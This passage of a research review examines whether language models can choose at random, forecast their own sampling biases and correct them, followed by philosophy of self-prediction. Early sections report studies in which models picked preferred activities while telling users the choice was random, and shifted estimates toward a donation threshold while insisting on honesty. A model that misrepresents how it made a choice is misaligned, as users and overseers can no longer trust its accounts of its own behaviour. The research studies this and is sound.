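Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested this with 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles, from taco dinners to bear hunting. They had each model rate every activity 20 times from 0 to 100. Then, in new conversations, they asked the model to settle a tie for a group of friends by picking one of two activities "completely at random", without considering any preferences. Each test used 10,000 pairings. In some tests the model could also call a tool, either a fair coin or a clock that returned the time to a millionth of a second.

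If the choices were random, an activity's rating would be unrelated to how often the model picked it. These are the correlations between the two:

| Model (reasoning effort) | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (extra high) | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
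| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra high) | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

For values near zero, the 95% intervals extend about 0.2 on either side, so none of the coin results differs clearly from zero. The clock helped much less than the coin, although GPT-5.5 at its extra-high setting used it in every reply. Models often read the time before deciding how it would determine their choice. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it let an even number stand for Mount Baldy. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule and picked Mount Baldy again.

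At maximum reasoning effort, both Claude models' choices had near-zero correlation with their ratings. This doesn't prove the choices were random, because a model that always chose the first activity offered would also have a correlation near zero.

### What the models said about their choices

A single run doesn't reveal whether preference decided it, so Betley and colleagues estimate the share of biased runs from the totals. They assume that a biased run always picks the preferred activity and an unbiased run picks it half the time. If $b$ is the share of biased runs and $f$ the frequency of the preferred activity,

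$$f = b + \tfrac12(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = 2f - 1$$

A model that picks the preferred activity in 70% of runs would therefore be biased in 40% of them. This figure depends on the assumption that each run is either biased or unbiased. Every run could instead have a 70% chance of picking the preferred activity, which would give the same total.

A judge model then sorted the reasoning from each run into three main categories. The model either admitted choosing what it preferred, warned that a language model can't be truly random but tried anyway, or presented the choice as random. Betley and colleagues attribute as much of the bias as possible to runs with an admission, then to runs with a warning, and only the remainder to runs presented as random. Suppose the 70% in the example above consists of 5% with an admission, 15% with a warning and 50% presented as random. The admissions and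 warnings can account for only 20 of the 40 points of bias, so at least 20% of all runs were both biased and presented as random.

Models rarely admitted the bias. They mostly presented the choice as random or warned that it could not be perfectly random. The "presented as random" category also includes runs in which the model didn't mention how it chose, so not all of these were explicit denials. Betley and colleagues plot the shares without giving the numbers. Models were less candid in the replies that users would see than in their reasoning. The researchers also examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, instead of the usual summaries, and found more warnings about imperfect randomness but no admissions of bias.

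In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 came close to admitting that its random choice was biased. It had to choose between fishing from a pier, which it rated at 53, and a trip to a bullfight, which it rated at 16. It imagined several coin flips, switched its answer repeatedly and wrote, "I keep gravitating to 1 which suggests bias". It then chose option 1, the fishing, and described the choice to the user as random. Betley and colleagues picked this example because the struggle was so visible, so it isn't typical. It does show that a model can sometimes infer the direction of its bias from its own draft choices.

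Treutlein acknowledged in an online discussion of *Value Leakage* that a model that denies its bias could be unaware of it or hiding it. The paper considers ignorance less plausible for the activity choices than for its other tasks, because the models' reasoning often contradicts their replies. Some models deliberately chose the activity they preferred and then told the user that the choice was random.

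It is more plausible that models don't know they are biased in another of the paper's tasks, where they estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached that side, while insisting that they were being honest. The estimated share of biased runs was about 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6.

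Statements of intent in the reasoning are also unreliable. *Counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour*, a follow-up on the donation task, found that in 81% of the chains of reasoning where the model named the side it was aiming for, it did so only after the answer was settled.

### Checking answers that models call random

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models for social bias by having them choose between two people or two sentences without enough information to decide. For instance, one question mentions a man and a woman who were late for a meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. Models sometimes replied that they were guessing or choosing at random.

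Marcuzzi and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders. Where the model appeared to claim randomness both times, they checked whether it had chosen the same person or sentence. They report the percentage of matches. Random choices would match 50% of the time. A model that always picks option A would score 0%, because swapping the order changes who is option A, and a model that always picks the woman would score 100%. These are the results for questions about gender:

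| Dataset | What the model decides | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Which sentence is odder | 59% | 75% | 82% |
| RedditBias | Which sentence is odder | 50% | 71% | 91% |
| BBQ | Who fits a description | 29% | 61% | 86% |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should get a benefit, such as a kidney | 35% | 54% | 90% |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who wrote an abusive message | 43% | 95% | 100% |

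The scale understates how lopsided the choices are. If a model picks the same person with probability $p$ in either order, the expected score is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so a score of 75% corresponds to picking one person about 85% of the time. A model can also score 50% without choosing randomly, for example if it splits evenly when the man comes first but always picks the man when the woman comes first.

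Marcuzzi and colleagues identified claims of randomness by searching for keywords such as "either", "unknown" and "uncertain", so some of the matching answers probably came from models that never claimed to choose at random. They therefore ran a second test, in which they told ten of the models to answer randomly. Llama 3.1 70B still attributed the abusive messages to the man about 96% of the time. GPT-OSS 120B usually chose the man more often than the woman by 85 percentage points, and the instruction reduced that gap to 15. Only some of the models behaved much as usual under this instruction, although the paper describes the behaviour as very similar.

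A model's claim to have chosen at random is therefore poor evidence that it did. Neither test shows what the models would have predicted, because nobody asked them how often they would choose each option.

### Three things a model could know

A model could recognise that language models are bad at choosing randomly. It could also predict which option it will choose too often on a given question, and by how much.

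Models sometimes warn users that their random choices are biased, so they clearly have general knowledge of the bias. They could have learned this from text about language models without learning anything about their own choices. The warning is also little help in predicting the answers to a particular question, because the bias varies with the question's wording and even its language. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 chose almost uniformly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when prompted in English, but its choices collapsed completely when it was prompted in Chinese. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) also found differences between prompt languages, and Japanese prompts produced the most varied numbers on average.

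The direction of a model's bias can reverse between two tasks in the same language. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Gemma 4 tended to favour the second of two letters when told to choose evenly between them. In a game whose prizes gave it no reason to prefer either action, it chose the first action in all 1,440 replies.

Evidence that models recognise the direction of their bias is limited. The remark about gravitating to option 1 is a single case. The activity ratings are more promising, because they come from separate conversations and still indicate which activities GPT-5.5 will favour. A model could therefore often predict the direction of its bias by considering which activity it would rate higher. Whether models make this connection is unknown, since Betley and colleagues asked them for ratings, not forecasts of their choices.

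The ratings don't measure the size of the bias. The correlation could be 0.82 whether the model picks its favourite activities 55% of the time or 95%. None of these experiments provides evidence that a model can predict this percentage.

To adjust its own odds, a model needs to know at least the direction. Let $d$ be the error, the executed probability minus the intended one. If the model knows only that it is biased, it might shift its odds by some amount $c$ in a direction it has to guess. Its average squared error is then

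$$\tfrac12(d-c)^2 + \tfrac12(d+c)^2 = d^2 + c^2$$

which is worse than doing nothing. If the model intends 50% and would execute 80%, a shift of 10 points in the right direction leaves an error of 20 points. But a shift of 70 points in that direction takes it to 10%, an error of 40. Knowing the direction therefore makes small corrections safe, and only knowing the size allows an exact one. The general knowledge is still a good reason to ask for a coin.

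### An experiment with all three distributions

No published experiment seems to have measured the intended, predicted and executed distributions for the same prompts. *Do Language Models Mix?* compares intended with executed probabilities, while Blandfort and Pawar compare predicted with executed rates. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) compares the distribution the task requires, the token distribution and the results.

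A suitable experiment could use 100 prompts. Sixty would ask for one of two letters with a probability of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, each in the 12 combinations of letters and order from *Do Language Models Mix?*. The other 40 would ask for an even choice between two everyday activities, using 20 pairs in both orders. Neutral activities are best, because models tend to give flattering answers about themselves. For each prompt, the researchers would then collect three sets of replies, all in fresh conversations:

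1. In 20 runs, they ask what probability each option should have, and whether the model would try to choose at random or give a single best answer.
2. In 20 more, they show the exact prompt, state the sampler settings and ask how many of 400 separate runs would end in each option.
3. In 400 runs, they give the model the prompt alone and count its choices.

This is 44,000 replies per model. With 400 runs, the margin of error is about 5 points for an even split, and even a perfect forecast would differ from the observed frequency by about 2 points on average. That is precise enough to detect execution gaps of the size seen in earlier experiments.

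Researchers would have to score each version of a prompt separately, because position biases cancel out when the versions are combined. In the symmetrical game from *Do Language Models Mix?*, all six models seemed to split their choices evenly overall, but they almost always chose the action listed first.

A model correctly predicts the direction of its bias if its predicted and actual probabilities of choosing an option are both above or both below the intended probability. The prediction also gives useful information about the size of the bias if it is closer to the actual probability than the intended probability is. Suppose a model intends to choose an option 50% of the time but chooses it 60% of the time. A prediction of 90% would get the direction right but be off by 30 points, while repeating the intended 50% would be off by only 10. A prediction of 65% would get the direction right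 and be off by 5 points.

A model could forecast some of its choices correctly without self-knowledge. If it has read that language models pick the likelier option, it could predict nearly all of its choices at targets of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. Choices with a 50% target are a better test because this rule doesn't apply to them. A second model should forecast the same choices from the same information, and the first should also forecast what AI agents in general would do. If the first model's forecasts about itself are more accurate than both of these, it probably knows something about its own bias that isn't common knowledge about language models.

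A correct forecast of 80% on an even choice is evidence that the model recognises its execution gap only if the model also said, in the first step, that it would try to choose evenly.

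## Whether knowing the gap is enough to correct it

Suppose a model aims to say "heads" two-thirds of the time, the optimal probability in the absent-minded driver problem, and correctly predicts that it will say it four-fifths of the time. It could aim for less than two-thirds so that its bias raises the actual rate to two-thirds.

### Aiming for a different number

Let $r(p)$ be the probability that the model executes when it intends $p$, and let $t$ be its target. The model should then intend the value $p^*$ for which

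$$r(p^*) = t$$

The odds of an option are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Suppose the model's executed odds are its intended odds raised to some power $a$:

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

Lowering the temperature to $1/a$ distorts a choice between two tokens in the same way. An exponent of 1 means no distortion, and a larger one makes the likelier option too frequent. Solving for the intention gives

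$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 2$ and a target of 2/3, the target odds are 2 to 1. If the model's intended probability is also 2/3, squaring the odds gives 4 to 1, so the model outputs "heads" with probability 0.80. To reach the target, the intended odds should be $\sqrt 2$ to 1, a probability of about 0.586, because squaring those odds gives 2 to 1.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of $a$. If $a is actually 4, intending 0.586 produces odds of $(\sqrt2)^4 = 4$ to 1, or 0.80. That is still closer to the target than the 0.94 the model would produce without correction. But if the model has no distortion, the correction creates an error of 8 percentage points.

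A single correct forecast isn't enough to find $p^*$, because it gives only one point on the curve. A model that predicts 80% might subtract its error of 13 points and aim for 53%. With $a = 2$, it would then say "heads" 57% of the time, which is 10 points too low and hardly better than the original error. To find $p^*$, the model needs to know how often it would say "heads" if it aimed for other probabilities.

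Even a model that knows its curve can use this method only if the target lies within the curve's range, the curve stays the same when the wording changes, and a new intention changes the token probabilities by the right amount.

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of the models in *Do Language Models Mix?*, illustrates the conditions about range and wording. When it answers immediately and the prompt lists the named letter first, the share of replies that pick that letter rises fairly gradually with the stated probability, from 38% at a stated 1% to 66% at 50% and 82% at 90%. A user who wants 2/3 could therefore ask for 50%, although no instruction that Foster tested would bring the rate down to 25%. When the prompt lists the same letter second, asking for 50% produces it in 96% of replies and even asking for 1% produces it in 74%, so the same correction fails badly and the user cannot get 2/3 at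 all.

The error also depends on how the prompt states the probability. Xiao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for a 0 or a 1 at 101 different target probabilities. Its average error was 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12 points with the best wording, which gave both probabilities. The best wording differed between the four models they tested, so it isn't safe to correct one model using another model's curve either.

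Telling a model what distribution to follow may change its token probabilities far too much or not enough. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose among five options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The logits of the top two options should differ by $\ln(0.40/0.30)$, or about 0.29. The logits of the model's two most likely answers were equal without the instruction, but differed by more than 16 with it. Arabi and colleagues found the opposite problem in a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which still gave "Heads" a probability of 68% when told to say it 0.5% of the time.

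### When no intention gives the right odds

Most of the reasoning models described earlier have a response curve close to a step. In the simplest case,

$$r(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p < \tfrac12 \\ b & \text{if } p = \tfrac12 \\ 1 & \text{if } p > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

where $b$ depends on the labels of the options and their order in the prompt. Intending 0.586 produces "heads" every time, and so does intending 2/3. Intending anything below 1/2 never produces it. The only remaining possibility is to intend exactly 1/2 and hope that $b$ happens to be 2/3.

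Knowing the gap is occasionally enough to correct it. At a stated probability of 50%, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the named letter in 67% of replies when the prompt listed that letter first and in 58% when the prompt listed it second. But a model that gets 67% with the letter listed first has no way to get 75% from the same prompt.

A model with this curve could perfectly predict its choices for every possible intention and still be unable to output "heads" two times in three, because it lacks control over its odds. Aiming above the threshold in two thirds of runs and below it in the rest would not help, since deciding which runs are which requires the same random choice.

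A very steep curve causes nearly the same difficulty as a true step. With an exponent of 50, the model would have to intend 50.35% to choose an option in 2/3 of runs. If it can only intend whole percentages, 50% yields 50% and 51% yields 88%, with nothing in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro's curve appears to be steeper still. With an exponent of 50, a model would choose an option in 12% of runs at a target of 49%, but Yang and Zhang found that Gemini never chose the first-listed word at that target.

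### Telling a model about its errors

Jang and colleagues tested directly whether GPT-4o samples better when it knows about its errors. In one version, the prompt reported the model's measured frequencies from 200 earlier runs, said that they were far from the target, and asked for the target distribution. In effect, this gave the model a perfect forecast of its uncorrected behaviour. In another version, the prompt explained that models tend to collapse onto one answer and told GPT-4o to counteract this. These are the total variation distances from the target:

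| Target | Plain request | With measured frequencies | With the bias explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice from 1 to 5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Fair coin | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The measured frequencies helped with the coin, although one side still came up in about 80% of calls. They made no difference to three of the five targets. Explaining the bias brought the 70/30 choice much closer to its target and helped with the even choice from 1 to 5. It made the other three worse, though the coin only slightly. In the fourth row, the model overcorrected, because a distance above 0.60 is possible only if it often gave answers that should have been rare or absent.

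GPT-4o also corrected poorly when the prompt ruled out its most common answer. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. For numbers from 1 to 10, ruling out 7 raised the share of 3s to 71%. A model that can predict only its most common answer, and avoids it, may become biased towards a different answer.

These tests are strong evidence that telling a model about the gap doesn't automatically correct it. They are weaker evidence about deliberate correction, because GPT-4o is an old model and the prompts for these versions didn't let it write out a calculation. The prompt with the measured frequencies also asked for the original target, not for a different number chosen to offset the bias. A reasoning model that knew its whole response curve could at least work out what number to aim for, though if the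 curve were step-shaped, often no number would produce the target.

### Correcting from a record of earlier choices

A model that can see its previous choices can correct an imbalance without a forecast, for example by saying "tails" after too many "heads". Yang and Zhang tested this by asking for two answers in one reply, each with a given probability of being "1". As that probability rose, the first answers still followed a step, but the second answers followed a zigzag. The second answer was nearly always "1" just below a target of 50% and nearly always "0" just above it. At 48%, a model would typically write "0" and then compensate with "1".

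Filling a quota would produce this pattern. With two answers and a target of 48% ones, the ideal number of ones is 0.96, which rounds to 1. A model that writes $D$ answers and gets as close to the target as it can will produce a share of ones equal to the multiple of $1/D$ nearest the target. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance to that multiple is $1/(4D)$.

Yang and Zhang report four times the area between the average response curve and the diagonal. This value is 1 for a perfect step and 0 for perfect sampling. If a model filled quotas, the value would be $1/D$ for $D$ answers, or 0.50 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.10 for ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro's values were 0.50, 0.25 and 0.14. Its average gets closer to the target with more answers, roughly as it would if the model were rounding to the nearest possible count.

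Foster gave models a record of their choices over ten decisions in a row, each with the same stated probabilities, and ran the same sequences without the record for comparison. At a target of 50%, the named letter's share changed as follows:

| Model | Without record | With record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% |
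| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |

Every model except Nemotron came within about 5 points of the target, but did so by switching letters between 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Fair coin flips would switch half the time on average. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

The record helped much less when the target odds were unequal, because alternating can't produce unequal odds. At a target of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, again compared with about 12 sequences expected. But over all the unequal targets, both Gemma and Qwen chose the less likely letter only about half as often as they should have. The other four models mostly kept choosing the likelier one. Haiku chose the less likely letter in 5 of 960 decisions, compared with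 about 166 if it had followed the stated probabilities.

With more than two options, the amount of history matters. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick digits from 0 to 9 one at a time. When it could see all its previous picks, it used each digit almost equally often, though it tended to avoid recent ones. When it could see only the last digit, it alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. The model needs the full record to find the digits it has neglected, because the last digit shows only what to avoid next. Even with the full record, models still sampled poorly from a bell curve.

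Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, turned the effect of history into a measure of bias. They asked eight models the same question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation. The B-score of an answer $a$ is the difference between its two frequencies:

$$B(a) = P_{\text{separate}}(a) - P_{\text{single}}(a)$$

When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations but only about 10% of the time within one conversation. The difference between these rates, called the B-score, is about 0.6. Across the questions asking for a random choice, its most common answer made up 77% of replies in separate conversations and 29% within one conversation. The B-score can reveal a bias even when nobody has specified the correct distribution, but it requires 60 replies per question.

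But a high B-score doesn't prove that the model was correcting a failed attempt at randomness. The share of GPT-4o's most common answer also fell from 89% to 68% on questions about its preferences and from 68% to 39% on hard factual questions, though nobody had asked for variety in either case. A model may avoid repeating itself, or take a repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong. Either would flatten the frequencies even if the model didn't know the target distribution.

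### Why the right average is not enough

A sequence can contain the right share of each option without behaving like a series of random draws. If a model chooses each of two letters half the time but switches letters 90% of the time, an opponent who has seen its last choice can guess the next one correctly 90% of the time.

The totals are also too regular. Let $X_i$ be 1 if choice $i$ is "heads" and 0 otherwise, with the same probability $p$ of heads each time. The variance of the number of heads in $N$ choices is

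$$N p(1-p) + 2\sum_{i<j} \operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

For independent draws, every covariance is zero. A model that compensates for earlier choices makes the covariances negative on balance, and one that always produces exactly the target number reduces the variance of the count to zero. Such compensation would distort a simulation of ten customers who each have a 15% chance of returning a product. If the customers were independent, 18% of such groups would include three or more returns. In a test by Yang and Zhang with ten answers and a target of 15%, most models wrote exactly one "1" far too often. Qwen 3 wrote no "1"s in 98.8% of replies, compared with 20% for independent draws.

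Compensation even defeats John von Neumann's method for getting fair results from a biased coin, which is to toss the coin twice, use the first result if the two differ, and start again if they match. If the tosses are independent, heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, so the bias cancels out. But if a model nearly always alternates, its two tosses nearly always differ, and the method returns the first toss with its full bias.

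Without shared memory, separate runs can't use a record of past choices to correct themselves, because each run starts with an empty record. If a thousand users each ask a model to choose once, they get a thousand first choices, which are the ones that follow a step. In Foster's sequences with unequal targets, Gemma and Qwen almost never chose the less likely letter first. A developer could pass a common record from run to run, but the runs would then have to wait for one another and would no longer be independent.

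A model could instead write a series of answers in each run and use only one of them. Using the last one doesn't work well, since even the ninth and tenth answers in Yang and Zhang's experiment were far from the target odds. They also doubt that picking one of the ten at random would work, because the number of "1"s varies too little between series. That objection seems mistaken if each run uses only one answer. When every series contains exactly one "1", a random pick returns "1" in 10% of runs, independently of the other runs. The drawbacks are that this rate is 10% when the target was 15%, and that the random pick has to come from outside the model. A model with an outside source of random numbers wouldn't need the series.

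### Getting the randomness elsewhere

Xiao and colleagues propose verbalised rejection sampling, which takes part of its randomness from a program. The program draws a 0 or a 1 with even odds, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects the number, the program draws again. To produce ones two-thirds of the time, the model should accept every 1 and half of the 0s. Out of 100 proposals, it would then keep about 50 ones and 25 zeros.

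The model still has to decide randomly which zeros to accept, but its errors there affect the result less. If it accepts 70% of the zeros instead of 50%, it keeps 50 ones and 35 zeros, so the share of ones is 59% instead of 67%. A 20-point error in the acceptance rate therefore causes only an 8-point error in the share of ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the method reduced the average error over all targets and wordings from about 20 points to 6, of which about 3 would occur by chance even with perfect sampling.

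Rejection sampling wouldn't help a model whose decisions follow a strict step function. For targets between 1/2 and 2/3, it should accept more than half of the zeros, so it would accept them all and produce an even split. Above 2/3, it would reject them all and produce only ones. At exactly 2/3, it would have to accept half the zeros, and the result would again depend on labels and order.

A random number from outside the model removes this problem. Such numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlike the ones models generate themselves, so a model that picks the named option whenever the number falls below the target only has to compare two numbers correctly. Foster offered six models a tool that returned such a number. On the task with stated probabilities, their average errors fell from between 15 and 19 points to between 1 and 3, about what chance alone would produce. This correction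 required no knowledge of a model's own bias, except perhaps enough to use the tool.

The tool didn't help when models didn't use it. In the matching-pennies game, Gemma seldom used it to get a number when the prizes were unequal, and the model's average error stayed at about 19 points. Foster estimated that an opponent who had studied the model's choices could still earn about 11% more than in equilibrium.

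The outside number must also differ between runs. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to make random choices, but the software that ran the code apparently started from the same seed (the number from which a program calculates a pseudo-random sequence) each time and returned the same results. The results became reliable only when the prompt told the models to set a new seed, for example from the current time, and they did so. When a model had to invent the seed itself, it chose some seeds more often than others, which brought back the original bias.

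*String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a way to do without an outside number. The model writes a long random string in its reasoning and then applies a fixed rule to turn the string into a choice. The method came close to the target probabilities with highly capable models, and the quality of the randomness improved with longer reasoning. A simplified case suggests why length helps. Suppose the string has $n$ independent characters, each of which is a 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise a 0, and the model says "heads" if the number of ones is even. The probability of heads is

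$$\tfrac12\left[1 + (1-2q)^n\right]$$

With $q = 0.1$, this is 90% for one character, 55% for ten and 51% for twenty. Many biased draws by the sampler can thus combine into a nearly fair one. Real strings are less random, because each character a model writes depends on the ones before it.

Random numbers help little when nobody can list the possible answers in advance, as when a model is asked for a typical opening line of a novel. Baldelli and colleagues give this as a reason to train models to sample better. They fine-tuned 12 models on mathematical distributions, and the models also improved on kinds of distribution they hadn't been trained on, including ones described in ordinary language. Training by Arabi and colleagues lowered the probability of "Heads" in the earlier example from 68% to 4%, still well above the target of 0.5%. Arabi and colleagues' best method without training removed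 only 19% of the error on their test distributions. Training changes the response curve itself, so the model can aim directly at the target without knowing the size of its earlier error.

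## Predictions that change the choice they predict

Suppose again that a model's target is to say "heads" two-thirds of the time, and it correctly predicts that without correction it will say "heads" 80% of the time. If it successfully uses this prediction to correct its output, it says "heads" in 67% of runs, so the prediction of 80% is accurate only for runs in which the model doesn't use it.

### Forecasts that the chooser reads

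When a researcher asks for a forecast in one conversation and counts choices in others, the forecast can't affect the choices unless the model is fine-tuned on it, which changes the model's weights. But when a model writes a forecast in its reasoning before choosing, the forecast is part of the text that determines the choice.

Let $g(s)$ be the probability that an agent performs an action after predicting that it will do so with probability $s$. The prediction is right only if

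$$g(s) = s$$

Mathematicians call such an $s$ a fixed point of $g$. Suppose the model above lowers its rate of 80% by however much its forecast exceeds two-thirds:

$$g(s) = 0.80 - \left(s - \tfrac23\right)$$

A forecast of 80% then produces "heads" 67% of the time, which hits the target but makes the forecast 13 points too high. A forecast of 67% produces 80%, because the model makes no correction. The only accurate forecast is about 73%, and it leaves the model 7 points off target. To be both accurate and on target, the model needs two separate forecasts, 80% without the correction and 67% with it. It bases the correction on the first, which remains accurate for uncorrected runs regardless of what the model does in this one.

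An accurate forecast always exists if $g$ is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the choice. Let $h(s) = g(s) - s$. Then $h(0) = g(0)$, which can't be negative, and $h(1) = g(1) - 1$, which can't be positive. Since $h$ is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that $h(s) = 0$ for some $s$ from 0 to 1, and therefore $g(s) = s$.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point. In the example, a model that started with a forecast of 80% and kept replacing it with the resulting rate would alternate between 80% and 67% forever.

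If $g$ jumps, there may be no accurate forecast at all. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who does the opposite of any prediction he is shown. A version with probabilities is

$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s < \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{if } s \ge \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Telling Bob that his chance of acting is below 50% makes him certain to act, and telling him any other chance makes him certain not to. Even the best forecast, exactly 50%, is off by 50 points. An observer who knows how Bob works can still predict him perfectly, as long as they don't tell him the prediction.

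An accurate forecast would be possible if Bob tossed a fair coin whenever the forecast was exactly 50%, or if his response fell steeply but continuously from 1 to 0. The second change might not help a model that writes its forecasts in whole percentages, because it can give only 101 different forecasts and a steep enough curve could cross the diagonal between two of them.

### Whether an agent can predict a choice it is still making

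Fixed points matter only when a chooser's forecast can influence its choice. An older dispute in philosophy concerns any agent making a decision, even one that never states a forecast. Spohn (1977) argued in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that a theory of decisions should not assign the agent any probabilities for the acts it is choosing between. Levi (2007) defends a similar thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, but accepts that people can assign probabilities to their own actions when they aren't deliberating about them.

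One argument, made by Spohn, appeals to freedom of choice and holds that it is absurd to assign probabilities to things one can bring about as one pleases. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting an act and deciding on it. Suppose neuroscientists have implanted a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and they tell you that they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You can predict the walk from what they tell you without having decided to take it. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but it rests on your reasons for acting. Spohn adds that probabilities for acts would play no role in a decision, since the agent picks the act it likes most, however probable that act is.

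The betting arguments use a common measure of a person's probabilities, the price they consider fair for a bet. Someone who considers rain 70% likely would consider 70 cents a fair price for a bet that pays \$1 if it rains. A bet on one's own act is different because the bettor can win it by doing the act. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), reconstructs Spohn's argument with an example in which act A is worth 4 units less to the agent than act B. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A brings a gain of 5, which is more than the 4 lost by doing A, so the agent should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds but a gain of only 2, so the agent should refuse it and do B. Because the decision depends on the gain rather than the odds, no betting rate could serve as the probability of A.

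In Levi's version, the rate would have to be 1. Suppose an agent prefers $a$ to $b$, and someone offers a bet that pays $S$ if the agent chooses $a$. The agent can pay any price up to $S$ without losing money, since it can choose $a$ and collect $S$. If the highest price it would accept measures its probability of choosing $a$, it must be certain that it will choose $a$. But then $b$ is no longer a real possibility, and the agent has nothing left to decide. Levi says this would leave principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out, though he doesn't call it incoherent.

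Rabinowicz replies that these arguments show a problem with measuring the probability, not that it doesn't exist. Offering the bet gives the agent a new reason to act, which changes the probability the bet was meant to measure. Hájek gives an everyday parallel in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), being highly confident of falling asleep tonight but much less so if a million dollars depended on it.

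Rabinowicz also describes a bet that avoids this problem. The agent agrees to a bet on A with price $C$ and stake $S$ before knowing whether it will have to buy or sell it. If its probability for A is $P$, buying is worth $PS - C$ on average and selling is worth $C - PS$. An agent that guards against the worse case will accept only if neither value is negative, which requires

$$P = \frac{C}{S}$$

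Because the agent has no idea which side it will be on, the agreement gives it no reason to do A or avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, so this isn't a practical way to measure probabilities. But it does show that a probability for one's own act can still be connected to betting.

Hájek answers the argument from freedom by pointing out that deliberating agents have plenty of evidence about what they will do. They know their past choices, and they may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Hájek also describes someone who likes red and white wine equally and tosses a fair coin to decide. That person faces a real choice and should give each wine a probability of one half.

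Joyce argues that deliberation produces evidence. Hájek discusses Joyce's 2002 suggestion that an agent's own will can outweigh any evidence available to onlookers. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, goes further and holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions because these beliefs are so closely tied to the actions' causes. In the notation above, believing that one will act would make $g(1) = 1$, and believing that one won't would make $g(0) = 0$. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that, on this account, agents would also be free to choose beliefs they form in response to evidence.

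The replies are a convincing defence of having such probabilities, but less so of using them as reasons, since "I will probably do A" is usually no reason to do A. Vavova captures this difference by describing the thesis as the claim that a deliberating agent shouldn't take into account evidence about what it is likely to do. Rabinowicz suggests one harmless use, which is to spend less time on options that one is unlikely to choose.

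Even the original thesis allows an agent to predict an execution gap. According to Rabinowicz, its defenders consider only the choice itself unpredictable, not whether the agent will carry it out. An agent that has settled on two-thirds and predicts 80% is predicting how it will carry out its choice. But Levi also requires an agent to be certain that it will carry out any option it chooses. If an agent expects to miss the two-thirds target, "say heads with probability two-thirds" would therefore not be an option for it, only something it could try to do.

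### Deliberation that feeds on its own forecasts

Brian Skyrms makes self-prediction part of the decision process, in a model that Harper (1993) summarises in *Dynamic Deliberation*. An agent starts with a probability for each of its acts, representing how undecided it is. It calculates the expected value of each act, raises the probabilities of acts with a higher expected value than its current mixture of acts, and uses the new probabilities to recalculate what it expects from the world, repeating these steps until the probabilities stop changing. Because each estimate affects the next, the model applies only to agents that use their own forecasts.

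An example in Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, involves a "mean demon" that predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and punishes it for that act. If the demon predicts correctly, act 1 costs the agent 50 and act 2 costs 100. If the agent does the other act, it loses nothing. Suppose the agent expects to choose act 1 with probability $p$, and therefore gives the same probability to the demon's having predicted act 1. The expected values are

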